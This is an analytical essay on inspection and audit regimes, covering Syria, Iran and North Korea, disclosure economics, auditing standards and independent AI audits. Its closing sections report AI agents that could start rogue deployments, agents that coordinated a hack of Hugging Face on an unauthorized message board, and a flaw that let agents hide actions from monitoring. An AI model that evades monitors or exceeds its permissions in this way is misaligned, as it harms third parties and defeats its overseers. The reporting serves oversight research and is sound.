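Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed more than a thousand people in Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It joined under Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*, so its consent was not free. The UN Security Council also gave inspectors the right to immediate and unfettered access to any site they needed to inspect.

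The threat got rid of a large arsenal without a war. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. It also declared 27 production facilities, and inspectors confirmed that all of them were destroyed. But the OPCW never accepted that the declaration was complete. From 2014 it listed 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might have kept.

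Attacks with sarin and chlorine continued. In July 2020 the OPCW's governing council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had and the facilities used for three attacks in March 2017, and to resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended some of its rights, including its right to vote.

Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) describes how Bashar al-Assad's government gradually stopped cooperating with inspectors without openly revoking its consent. When the OPCW proposed talks in Damascus for May 2021, Syria took until August to reply and then suggested October. It refused a visa to a member of the inspection team who had visited repeatedly over seven years. It also moved, without permission, gas cylinders that were evidence in an investigation, and ignored questions about their remains. Other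 governments found it hard to punish these refusals because each was small enough to look like a dispute over paperwork.

Assad's government fell in December 2024. The inspectors' legal powers stayed the same, since Syria's obligations do not depend on who governs it, but the new rulers had fought Assad and wanted other countries to accept them. Few cases come closer to a test of how much a government's attitude matters when inspectors' formal powers do not change.

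In 2025 inspectors began visiting places where they suspected chemical weapons work. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its report for May, says that more than 100 locations may have been involved besides the 26 that Assad had declared. Inspectors had visited more than 20 of these. They thought at least four might belong on the declaration, but did not yet know what had been done there. They had also interviewed former weapons experts and found traces of chemical warfare agents in deteriorating buried barrels.

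The largest find came that month, when a team visited several undeclared sites near the northern coast and in central Syria. It found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the bombs matched those used in two attacks in 2017, and that the rockets matched those fired at Ghouta in 2013. Syria's representative at the OPCW counted more than 70 munitions and said the find also included ingredients for sarin, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*.

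Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria* reports that a British diplomat told the Security Council the find proved Assad had lied when he denied having an active chemical weapons program after 2014. The find proves that his declaration was incomplete, but it is weaker evidence of an active program, because the munitions could have been in storage since before 2014. The sarin attacks of 2017 are better evidence that Syria could still make and use the weapons.

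In June 2026 Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities, a chemical used to make nerve agents and the empty munitions to its declaration. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, told the Security Council in September that inspectors had gone to the site in August, checked that stocks there matched the new declaration and watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs (transcript in United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). It was the first destruction of Syrian chemical munitions that the OPCW had verified since 2014. Because the bombs were empty, destroying them removed a means of delivering poison gas but did not eliminate any of the gas itself.

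Iraq's admissions in 1995 made foreign analysts trust it less, because it was confessing to its own lies. Syria's new rulers were exposing lies told under Assad, and the OPCW restored Syria's rights in July even though most of the 26 issues were still open. A new government can therefore gain from a disclosure that would have damaged the old one, which makes the new Syrian government's declarations more believable than Assad's.

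Inspectors still face obstacles despite Syria's cooperation. Syria had reported 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo, but they disappeared, and its army opened an investigation. In March 2026 inspectors had to leave the country for several weeks because of threats to their safety. Syria's UN ambassador said Israeli attacks had at times stopped the work completely. Records and sites are also damaged. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* quotes the foreign minister on land mines and on files that Assad's government hid or destroyed.

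Inspectors visited a little over 20 suspected locations in about 14 months, and at that pace, even without interruptions, they would need around six years to see 100. The OPCW has started a full inventory of sites, equipment and munitions, which OPCW (2026) calls a "comprehensive reassessment" of the whole program. In early November 2026 a team identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*, a report by SANA, the Syrian state news agency.

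Syria had at last opened its sites, but that month the inspectors ran short of money. The OPCW was missing a quarter of its $91 million yearly budget, mostly because the United States had not paid its full share. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that Washington had paid only 20 percent of its 2026 contribution by October. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, planned to pause deployments to Syria in December.

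The OPCW refused for more than a decade to call Syria's declaration complete, so it gave no false assurance. Its inspectors were right to doubt Assad, but they could not show other governments where most of the missing weapons were. Their formal right to go anywhere was of limited use while Syrian officials controlled visas, security and the witnesses. It became far more useful once the people who knew about the program could talk freely and the government wanted the weapons found.

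### Iran and the loss of consent

Iran accepted unusually close inspection in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors could visit its main enrichment plant at Natanz every day. They also monitored the production of centrifuge parts and tracked uranium from the time mined ore was processed. To build a bomb in secret, Iran would have needed a hidden source of uranium and centrifuges as well as a hidden plant. If Iran objected to a visit to an undeclared site, a dispute procedure could delay inspectors for up to 24 days. That might be long enough to empty a small laboratory, but not to remove all traces of an enrichment plant.

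Iran agreed under heavy pressure from sanctions, but it had bargained for years and got real concessions, so its consent was freer than Syria's in 2013. The agreement also discouraged Iran from withdrawing that consent, because UN sanctions could return automatically if Iran broke its terms. It constrained the other side much less. The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

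Iran then withdrew its consent in steps. It exceeded the limits on enrichment from 2019, ended the additional access in February 2021 and removed cameras in June 2022. Inspectors were losing track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, but under its older safeguards agreement they could still visit its declared enrichment plants and measure its uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on June 13, 2025, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

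Israel attacked Iran that day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the remaining inspectors left in early July. Some later returned to undamaged facilities, but by November 2025 they still had not been able to check the bombed enrichment plants or the highly enriched uranium. The strikes may have set Iran's program back a long way, but they also left nobody outside Iran able to verify a stockpile that inspectors had previously measured. The occupation of the Ruhr similarly left the Allies unable to check German weapons in 1923.

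After war broke out again in 2026, Duelfer argued in *Coercive Disarmament in Iran* that it would have to end with intrusive inspections. His model is the inspection regime imposed on Iraq in 1991, in which he served. He stresses that the regime rested on a ceasefire rather than a peace treaty, so the threat of renewed force remained, and that Iraq could not freely sell its oil until the inspectors reported that it had complied.

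Duelfer doubts that anyone could simply repeat the arrangement, and he thinks the Security Council is unlikely to agree on it. The IAEA has the most expertise, but it answers to many governments, and he doubts that they would give it powers strong enough to satisfy Washington. He also finds it hard to imagine an inspectorate run by the United States with no international component. He suggests a new organization as one possibility but makes no specific proposal.

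He also expects the inspections to be dangerous and the accounting extremely difficult. War destroys or scatters the records, buildings and equipment that inspectors use to work out what existed before. Troops would have to protect the inspectors from unexploded bombs and from armed groups that the government might not control. Troops could get inspectors into a ruined plant, but the inspectors would still need Iranian scientists to tell them what had been there and where it had gone.

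Iraq was promised in 1991 that disarmament would end the sanctions, but Saddam Hussein stopped believing it. Iran's leaders would find a new promise of relief harder to believe than Iraq did, because they have seen the United States reimpose sanctions while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying.

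## What a refusal of access proves

When Iran kept inspectors out of its bombed enrichment plants, it may have been hiding uranium, but it also had reason to fear that their findings would help Israel and the United States choose new targets. Outsiders had to judge how much the refusal proved. Inspectors who work by consent often face this problem, but a party's choice to grant or refuse access also gives them evidence that inspectors who can compel access everywhere never get.

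### Why honest parties open up

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, about sellers who know how good their products are and can prove it to buyers. Suppose eleven companies have safety scores from 0 to 10, one at each score, and any of them can show its score for free. If all of them stay silent, customers assume the average, which is 5, so the companies with 6 or more gain by showing their scores. Customers then know that the silent companies have scores between 0 and 5 and assume 2.5, so the companies with 3, 4 and 5 show theirs too. The average among the silent companies falls to 1, so the company with 2 shows its score, and then to 0.5, so the company with 1 does the same. Only the company with 0 has no reason to show its score.

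Nobody forced the companies to disclose anything. But the result holds only if showing the score costs nothing, nobody can fake one, and customers know that every company has a score and draw the right conclusion when a company doesn't show it.

In an inspection, letting the inspectors in is the equivalent of showing a score. Coe and Vaynman (2019) reach a similar result for arms agreements in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, two rivals could always agree on a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because an honest state would lose nothing by opening up.

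The argument weakens quickly once some innocent parties refuse. Suppose 20 of 100 parties are hiding a violation and all 20 refuse inspection.

| Share of innocent parties that refuse | Total refusals | Chance that a refusing party is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100% |
| 10% | 28 | 71% |
| 50% | 60 | 33% |
| All | 100 | 20% |

In the last row, outsiders learn nothing new from a refusal. In the second row, consent does surprisingly well, clearing 72 parties, all of them innocent. An inspector who could enter all 100 sites and had an 80 percent chance of detecting a violation would clear 84 parties, four of them guilty. That inspector would also catch 16 violators, while the one who needs consent would have 28 refusals and no proof against anyone.

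These figures assume that every violator refuses, but violators will refuse only if they think the inspectors are likely enough to catch them. In the inspection game, a violator with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4 loses 4 on average by admitting inspectors who have an 80 percent chance of catching it, and 1.5 by admitting inspectors who have a 30 percent chance. If it would lose 2 by refusing, through lost trade or sanctions, it will turn away the good inspectors and admit the poor ones. Gaddafi and Assad both let inspectors in and kept some of their weapons where the inspectors were unlikely to find them.

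Agreement can still be informative when some violators risk inspection. Suppose that 5 of the 20 violators and 72 of the 80 innocent parties agree to be inspected. Agreement alone then lowers the chance that a party is guilty from 20 percent to 6.5 percent. If inspectors with a 60 percent chance of detecting a violation then find nothing, it falls to 2.7 percent.

### Innocent reasons to refuse

Coe and Vaynman explain innocent refusals by a trade-off between transparency and security. Access that shows a state is keeping an agreement may also show a rival where the state is weak. Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period the first state can pay a cost k to try to build a weapon, with a probability λ of succeeding. If it succeeds, the other side finds out at once. If it fails, the other side notices the attempt with probability τ. Either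 way, discovery costs the state S, the benefits of the agreement. If G is what it gains from having the weapon, and the periods are short enough to ignore discounting, the state complies when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose an attempt to get a weapon has a 10 percent chance of success and costs 0.5, and the agreement is worth 10. Deterring the attempt requires a detection probability of at least 17 percent if the weapon is worth 30, and at least 50 percent if it is worth 60.

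In the model, openness also has an upper limit, beyond which the watching state learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If that limit is 40 percent detection in this example, the two states can agree on the lesser weapon but not the greater one. An honest state would then refuse the access its rival needs.

A refusal of inspection may show that a government has a secret without showing what kind. In the disarmament talks of the early 1930s, Britain resisted inspection because it had too few weapons. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspections might disclose stocks of war material that had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Britain had promised under the Locarno treaties to defend France against German attack, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if inspectors saw the "bareness of the cupboard", as the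 First Lord of the Admiralty called it in a remark quoted by Coe and Vaynman. The United States was also reluctant, partly because it did not want Japan to learn about its defenses in the Philippines.

In Iraq, the same office that concealed banned weapons work also protected Saddam Hussein. His palaces were big enough to hide a weapons program, but he also lived in them, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams while the US government was encouraging plots against him. Coe and Vaynman, citing research by Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. Senior American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, though some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also be worried about his own safety.

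Coe and Vaynman probably claim too much when they say that Iraq would otherwise have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. Iraq was hiding real programs in 1991, and its officials were still covering up old lies later. Its record shows that one government's refusals can mean different things a few years apart.

Some refusals of access hide only embarrassing facts. In the 1980s the Soviet leadership concluded that its generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

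### Technologies that make innocent refusals more likely

How often innocent parties refuse access depends partly on what the inspectors want to see. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology. Inspectors need closer access when military and civilian versions look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

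| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no intrusive inspection |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". Their pattern fits the disclosure argument, though they scored the technologies themselves from case studies, so it is less independent of their theory than a statistical test would be. A state that refuses inspection of a reactor gives up a chance to clear itself and protects few other secrets. But perhaps any state would refuse to let foreigners search its computer networks for cyber weapons, so that refusal proves little.

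The hardware for training AI models falls in between. A large cluster of chips is easy to recognize, but the same machines may serve commercial customers, permitted research and intelligence agencies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, training processes and how a company divides its computing power among projects. Competitors would value all of this information, so a company may withhold it without having a safety problem to hide.

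Confidentiality is a weaker excuse for refusing access when a company has already shown similar material to someone else. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely open sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired security testers under controlled terms. If an AI developer shows its training records to an investor but refuses a safety auditor who offers the same confidentiality, it probably has some reason besides protecting trade secrets.

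### What managed access changes

Under managed access, inspectors see only the information they need to check the agreed claim, so an honest party has less to lose by agreeing. For the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, the United States devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Americans knew the Soviets could still hide some violations, but judged that the arrangement would detect enough. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also propose using AI tools to analyze or summarize information too sensitive to share directly.

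A refusal of managed access can be stronger evidence of guilt than a refusal of full access. If all violators refuse either kind, but half of innocent parties refuse full access and only 10 percent refuse managed access, the chance that a refusing party is guilty rises from 33 to 71 percent. This is especially useful in a challenge inspection, where the host has had no chance to negotiate over the particular site. But covers and shrouds can also help a violator, and some violators will accept managed access when they would have refused full access.

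The host must also believe that the limits will hold. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspectorate that tells each side only whether the other is complying. This would avoid the trade-off if both governments trusted the inspectorate, but a host may suspect it of bias or fear that a rival's spies have infiltrated it, as happened to the inspectorate in Iraq.

In *Proving the Negative*, the War on the Rocks article that drew on the test-ban talks, Daley (2026) warns that monitoring could reveal useful information to a rival even if the inspectorate were trustworthy. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large AI training runs and accept monitoring of them. Each report might contain very little, but a series of reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could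 combine this information with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and published research.

Suppose a monitor learns only what share of a laboratory's chips is busy each week. The figure stays near 95 percent for ten weeks, then drops to 40, and a new model appears three months later. After two or three such cycles, a rival can predict the next release, even though the laboratory never disclosed its schedule and each weekly figure was harmless alone. Daley adds that the host must also consider what future AI systems could infer from stored data, which nobody can estimate well when signing the agreement.

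Daley's proposed standard is "filterability". The monitoring system itself would have to separate the compliance claim from the host's other secrets, because inspectors' promises to ignore those secrets would not be enough. The host would also have to be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Daley considers it a conjecture that anyone can build such a system for AI computing against a hostile state. If nobody can, honest governments will still have good reasons to refuse access, and outsiders should be slower to treat a refusal as evidence of guilt.

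### North Korea in 1992 and 1993

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but brought its inspection agreement into force only in April 1992, nearly five years late. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), part of an official history of the agency, reports that North Korea's declaration that May listed a small reactor at Yongbyon and a "radiochemical laboratory". The laboratory was in fact a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said this was all it had extracted, in a single operation in 1990.

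IAEA inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste. Each reprocessing operation leaves waste that should match the plutonium it produced, because both come from the same fuel. These samples did not match, and in an April 1993 briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), the agency's director general, Hans Blix, compared them to "two gloves which don't match". The mismatch indicated that there was both plutonium and waste that the inspectors had not seen. The analysis also suggested that there had been several reprocessing operations, but it could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

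Blix told the Council that mistakes in first declarations are common and that inspectors usually clear them up. This time they wanted samples from two places at Yongbyon. Officials had briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building with military equipment inside. Satellite pictures later showed that the building had a lower level, hidden by landscaping. The pictures also showed North Korea covering the other site with earth and planting trees on it. A few kilograms of plutonium are about the size of a fist, but reprocessing produces some 200 cubic meters of waste per kilogram, so the waste was much harder to hide.

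Blix first asked for a visit under a standing invitation from North Korea's atomic energy minister, hoping this would be less dramatic than a formal demand. When that failed, he requested a special inspection in February 1993, the first time the IAEA had tried to use this power at an undeclared site. North Korea said both sites were military and objected to the agency's use of information from a third party. On March 12 it announced that it would leave the treaty. In a statement reproduced in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), it said that accepting the inspection would "legitimize the espionage acts by the United States" and lead to demands for one military site after another.

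A week later Blix offered to discuss arrangements that would protect military secrets, provided inspectors could still take samples. North Korea again refused to discuss a special inspection. If it had nothing to hide except military equipment, it could have explored this offer. But the offer did little to address its stated fear, because North Korea regarded the agency as an arm of American intelligence, and the agency had indeed used American satellite pictures.

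A reasonable observer could treat the refusal as evidence of guilt, but not as decisive evidence. A refusal multiplies the odds of guilt by how much more often guilty parties refuse than innocent ones. Suppose all guilty states in North Korea's position would refuse, and half of innocent ones would. The refusal then doubles the odds. An observer who had thought guilt 20 percent likely would now think it 33 percent likely, and one who already thought it 80 percent likely because of the samples would move to 89 percent. In this example, most of the case against North Korea comes from samples it had allowed inspectors to take.

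On April 1, the IAEA's board found that North Korea was not complying with its inspection agreement and that the agency was "not able to verify" that nobody had diverted nuclear material to weapons. The board did not find that anyone had diverted material. It could establish a violation without proving that North Korea had hidden plutonium, because the agreement required North Korea to give access and refusing was itself a breach. But the refusal could not show how much plutonium, if any, North Korea was hiding, because a state hiding 90 grams might refuse in the same way as one hiding 8 kilograms, the amount the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

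Establishing the breach also did not get the inspectors in. On May 11 the Security Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" North Korea to honor its agreement. In June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty one day before it would have taken effect. It accepted normal inspections of the seven sites it had declared, but continued to obstruct them. North Korea was using access to bargain. A 1994 IAEA report records that it later permitted some measures it had blocked at the reprocessing plant, as "a special exception" linked to its talks with Washington.

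North Korea also destroyed some evidence that inspectors might have been able to replace with evidence from the refused sites. In May 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct how long each part had been inside. That history would have helped them estimate how much plutonium the reactor had made.

The United States proposed sanctions in June 1994, and North Korea repeated its warning that sanctions would mean war. After former President Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang, the two governments reached an agreement in October. North Korea would freeze its plutonium program in return for two modern reactors, fuel oil and better relations. Inspectors would not see the waste sites until builders had finished a significant part of the reactor project, which observers expected to take at least five to seven years. Fischer thinks Washington decided it could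 tolerate not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, but could not tolerate further production. At the end of 1995 the IAEA still could not say whether the 1992 declaration was complete. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, does not show whether it was, because by then the country had separated more plutonium from later fuel.

### How financial auditors handle missing access

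The IAEA board's phrase "not able to verify" is close to what a financial auditor writes when a company withholds evidence. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, which auditors in many countries follow, the auditor first asks managers to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells those who oversee them, usually the company's board, and looks for the evidence elsewhere. For example, if a company won't let the auditor count the goods in a warehouse, shipping and sales records may be enough.

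If they are not, the auditor's opinion depends on how much could be wrong. Suppose the warehouse holds 6 percent of the company's assets. An error there could be material, meaning large enough to affect readers' decisions, but confined to one part of the accounts. The auditor then gives a qualified opinion that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of the missing evidence. If the company instead withholds the bank records for all its businesses, the possible errors could be both material and pervasive. The auditor must then resign, where that is practical and legal, or issue a disclaimer, which gives no opinion on the accounts.

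To issue an adverse opinion, which states that the accounts are wrong, an auditor needs evidence of errors, and a refusal of access is not enough. The standard warns that a restriction imposed by managers may affect the auditor's view of the risk of fraud, so auditors can draw an adverse inference when deciding where else to look without reporting that inference as a finding. This approach is sensible when innocent refusals are common, because readers learn which part of the accounts nobody checked and can judge why for themselves.

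Financial auditors cannot force open a warehouse, but others can penalize a company that refuses them access. Lenders may call in loans, and American securities regulators generally do not accept annual accounts on which the auditor has disclaimed an opinion. When North Korea refused access, the IAEA issued a statement similar to an auditor's disclaimer, but the Security Council attached no penalty to it. An AI auditor could also report which passages a developer had redacted, or that it had ended the audit early, but this would do the developer little harm unless customers, insurers or regulators insisted on a complete opinion.

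## What AI developers have let outside auditors see

In 2026 several AI developers voluntarily gave outside auditors access to unreleased models, internal records and staff. The developers nearly always kept some control over what the auditors could publish. How much assurance such an audit gives depends on what the auditors saw and what they had to take on trust. The AI Assurance Levels, which Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026, grade audits on both.

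### The four AI Assurance Levels

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | One system, mostly by sending it questions with its safety filters on or off, plus some company documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Parts of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, records of compute use and decisions, staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
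| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Every model in full, and any process, decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident records from the hardware, and unannounced inspections of buildings | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain.

An AAL-1 audit can show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as writing working code for a cyberattack, if standard tests are enough to bring it out. It can also reveal glaring gaps in a company's safety documents, but not whether staff follow those documents. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, read its decision records and ask staff how things work in practice. This lets them catch carelessness and notice if the company reported only its most favorable results.

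AAL-1 and AAL-2 auditors both assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-1 auditors largely accept its statements. AAL-2 auditors collect more evidence themselves but assume that the parts they sampled are typical of the rest. Neither kind of audit would find a training run that the company had decided to hide.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company is breaking a rule through carelessness and a 10 percent chance that it is doing so in secret. An AAL-2 audit might have an 80 percent chance of finding the careless violation but only a 5 percent chance of finding the secret one. After a clean report, the chance of a careless violation falls to about 2.2 percent. The chance of a secret one rises slightly, to about 10.4 percent, because the audit would have caught most careless violations but few secret ones.

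AAL-3 auditors could detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, provided the company kept good records of its compute. The audit would still depend on trust that the monitoring equipment worked and that at least one auditor was honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues think a very skeptical party would not rely on such an audit when the stakes were very high.

AAL-4 is meant to satisfy even that party, for example if the United States and China wanted to check each other's compliance with shared safety rules. Several independently chosen teams would monitor the company continuously and visit without warning. They would also pay whistleblowers who reported hidden compute, and destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They called AAL-3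 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought heavy investment might make AAL-4 possible by late 2027.

AAL-2 auditors also have to confirm that the system they tested is the one the company deploys, which testers do not always do. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute did not finish checking the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model, so its work gives AAL-1 assurance at most for those safeguards.

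### Whether AAL-4 needs compulsion

Unannounced inspections can be arranged by consent. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to them by treaty, under which inspectors named the missile base they wanted to see only after landing in the country. A company could likewise agree by contract to surprise visits and to let someone else choose its auditors. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 would probably need government involvement, for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information, but none of these reasons requires the government to enter a company by force.

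However, the consent would have to be binding, and the better the audit, the more it would have to cost to withdraw. A guilty company has more reason to avoid good inspectors than poor ones, so a contract strong enough to keep it in a weak audit could be too weak to keep it in a good one. With a gain of 1 from the violation and a penalty of 4, withdrawing would have to cost more than 4.75 to keep a guilty company in an audit with a 95 percent chance of catching it. The company might have to put up a large deposit, or its insurers and main customers might have to agree in advance to drop it if it turned auditors away.

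Compulsory inspection would still cover developers and projects that a contract cannot. Some developers would never sign, and a company that had signed could run a secret project through a supplier that had not. Rival governments also have no court to enforce a contract between them, so their consent binds them only while each has more to lose by leaving than by staying, as Russia showed when it stopped admitting American inspectors under New START.

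### METR's pilot at four companies

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did most of the audits of 2026. Three of its staff also helped write the AAL proposal. METR takes no payment for this work, but AI companies give it free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research. It sometimes tests released models without their developers' involvement, as it did in 2025 with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. But it needs a company's consent to study an unreleased model or how the company uses one.

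From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR studied whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.) According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before answering. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored their agents.

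METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against security measures. It expected this to change substantially within months.

The companies could not veto the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements that required METR to submit some reports for approval. But each company could redact non-public information about itself. It could also leave before approving that information for publication, without outsiders learning that it had taken part.

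Letting companies leave an audit silently does not necessarily weaken the assurance about those that stay. Suppose ten companies join an audit, two of them have a serious problem, and the auditors have an 80 percent chance of finding each problem. If every company that is found out leaves, an average of 8.4 companies remain, and about 4.8 percent of those still have a problem. If the auditors had instead published everything, the same percentage of companies with clean reports would have a problem. But the public loses any warning about the companies that left, because it cannot draw an adverse inference from a company's absence without knowing that the company ever joined.

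A combined report also makes the industry look safer if the company with the worst safeguards drops out. METR's main conclusions were about the four companies together, and readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then left.

METR says its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment calls. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. It also announced redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions.

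The pilot covered whole companies, as an AAL-2 audit should, but it is closer to AAL-1 because it lasted only a month and relied heavily on what the companies told METR. In a separate exercise, Anthropic let METR test its monitoring of internal agents by trying to get past it, which is better evidence than a description of the monitoring. A reader can be fairly confident that agents at leading developers were already capable enough to be a concern in early 2026, since the companies had little reason to exaggerate the danger. The conclusion that the agents could not have made a rogue deployment robust depends more on whether the companies described their security honestly. Neither conclusion rules out a problem at any particular company.

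### Two examinations of OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a software company widely used by AI developers. OpenAI then let two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of METR's report, says that two METR staff and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They focused on the week from July 7 to July 13. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI did not pay for the work, and all earlier accounts had come from the parties involved.

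METR's August 26 report described how the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

Six days is far too short for AAL-2, even though the investigators saw internal records that an AAL-1 audit would not normally include. They also had an easier task than most auditors, because they already knew that something had gone wrong and when. Their report gives good assurance about what the agents did that week, but almost no assurance that nothing similar happened in other weeks. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) notes that OpenAI has since been reviewing its agents' activity and notifying other organizations whose systems the agents affected.

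In a trial of a different arrangement, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11 to examine its internal safeguards. CNA reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that could not leave the premises.

METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses, including a way for agents to hide many of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on and before July 21, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

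OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary, on October 22. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood had agreed not to disclose on their own whether it had done so. Readers therefore cannot tell whether anything is missing or whether it matters. A financial auditor who could not see part of a company's accounts, by contrast, would say which part.

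The access to this one system was close to AAL-2, but the time and staffing, three weeks and two people, were closer to AAL-1. Readers can believe the weaknesses were real, because OpenAI acknowledged them and says it fixed them. They must rely on OpenAI's word for whether the fixes work and whether the safeguards have other weaknesses.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain why it considers its models safe enough, and METR had reviewed two of them earlier in the year. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear.

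In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of a section on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case rested on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also reports that Anthropic had supplied its internal review of the report, some internal monitoring results and details of the survey. So an auditor that depends on consent can publish a damaging opinion, at least about a company's reasoning.

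METR studied the same subject much more closely from August 12 to October 29. The subject matters because if AI greatly speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities could appear faster than a company can prepare for them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers. METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages and published a redacted version on November 5.

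METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It measured improvement with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and thought most of it was due to AI. It saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress in the next 12 months, but said its view had changed during the assessment and it might have missed one.

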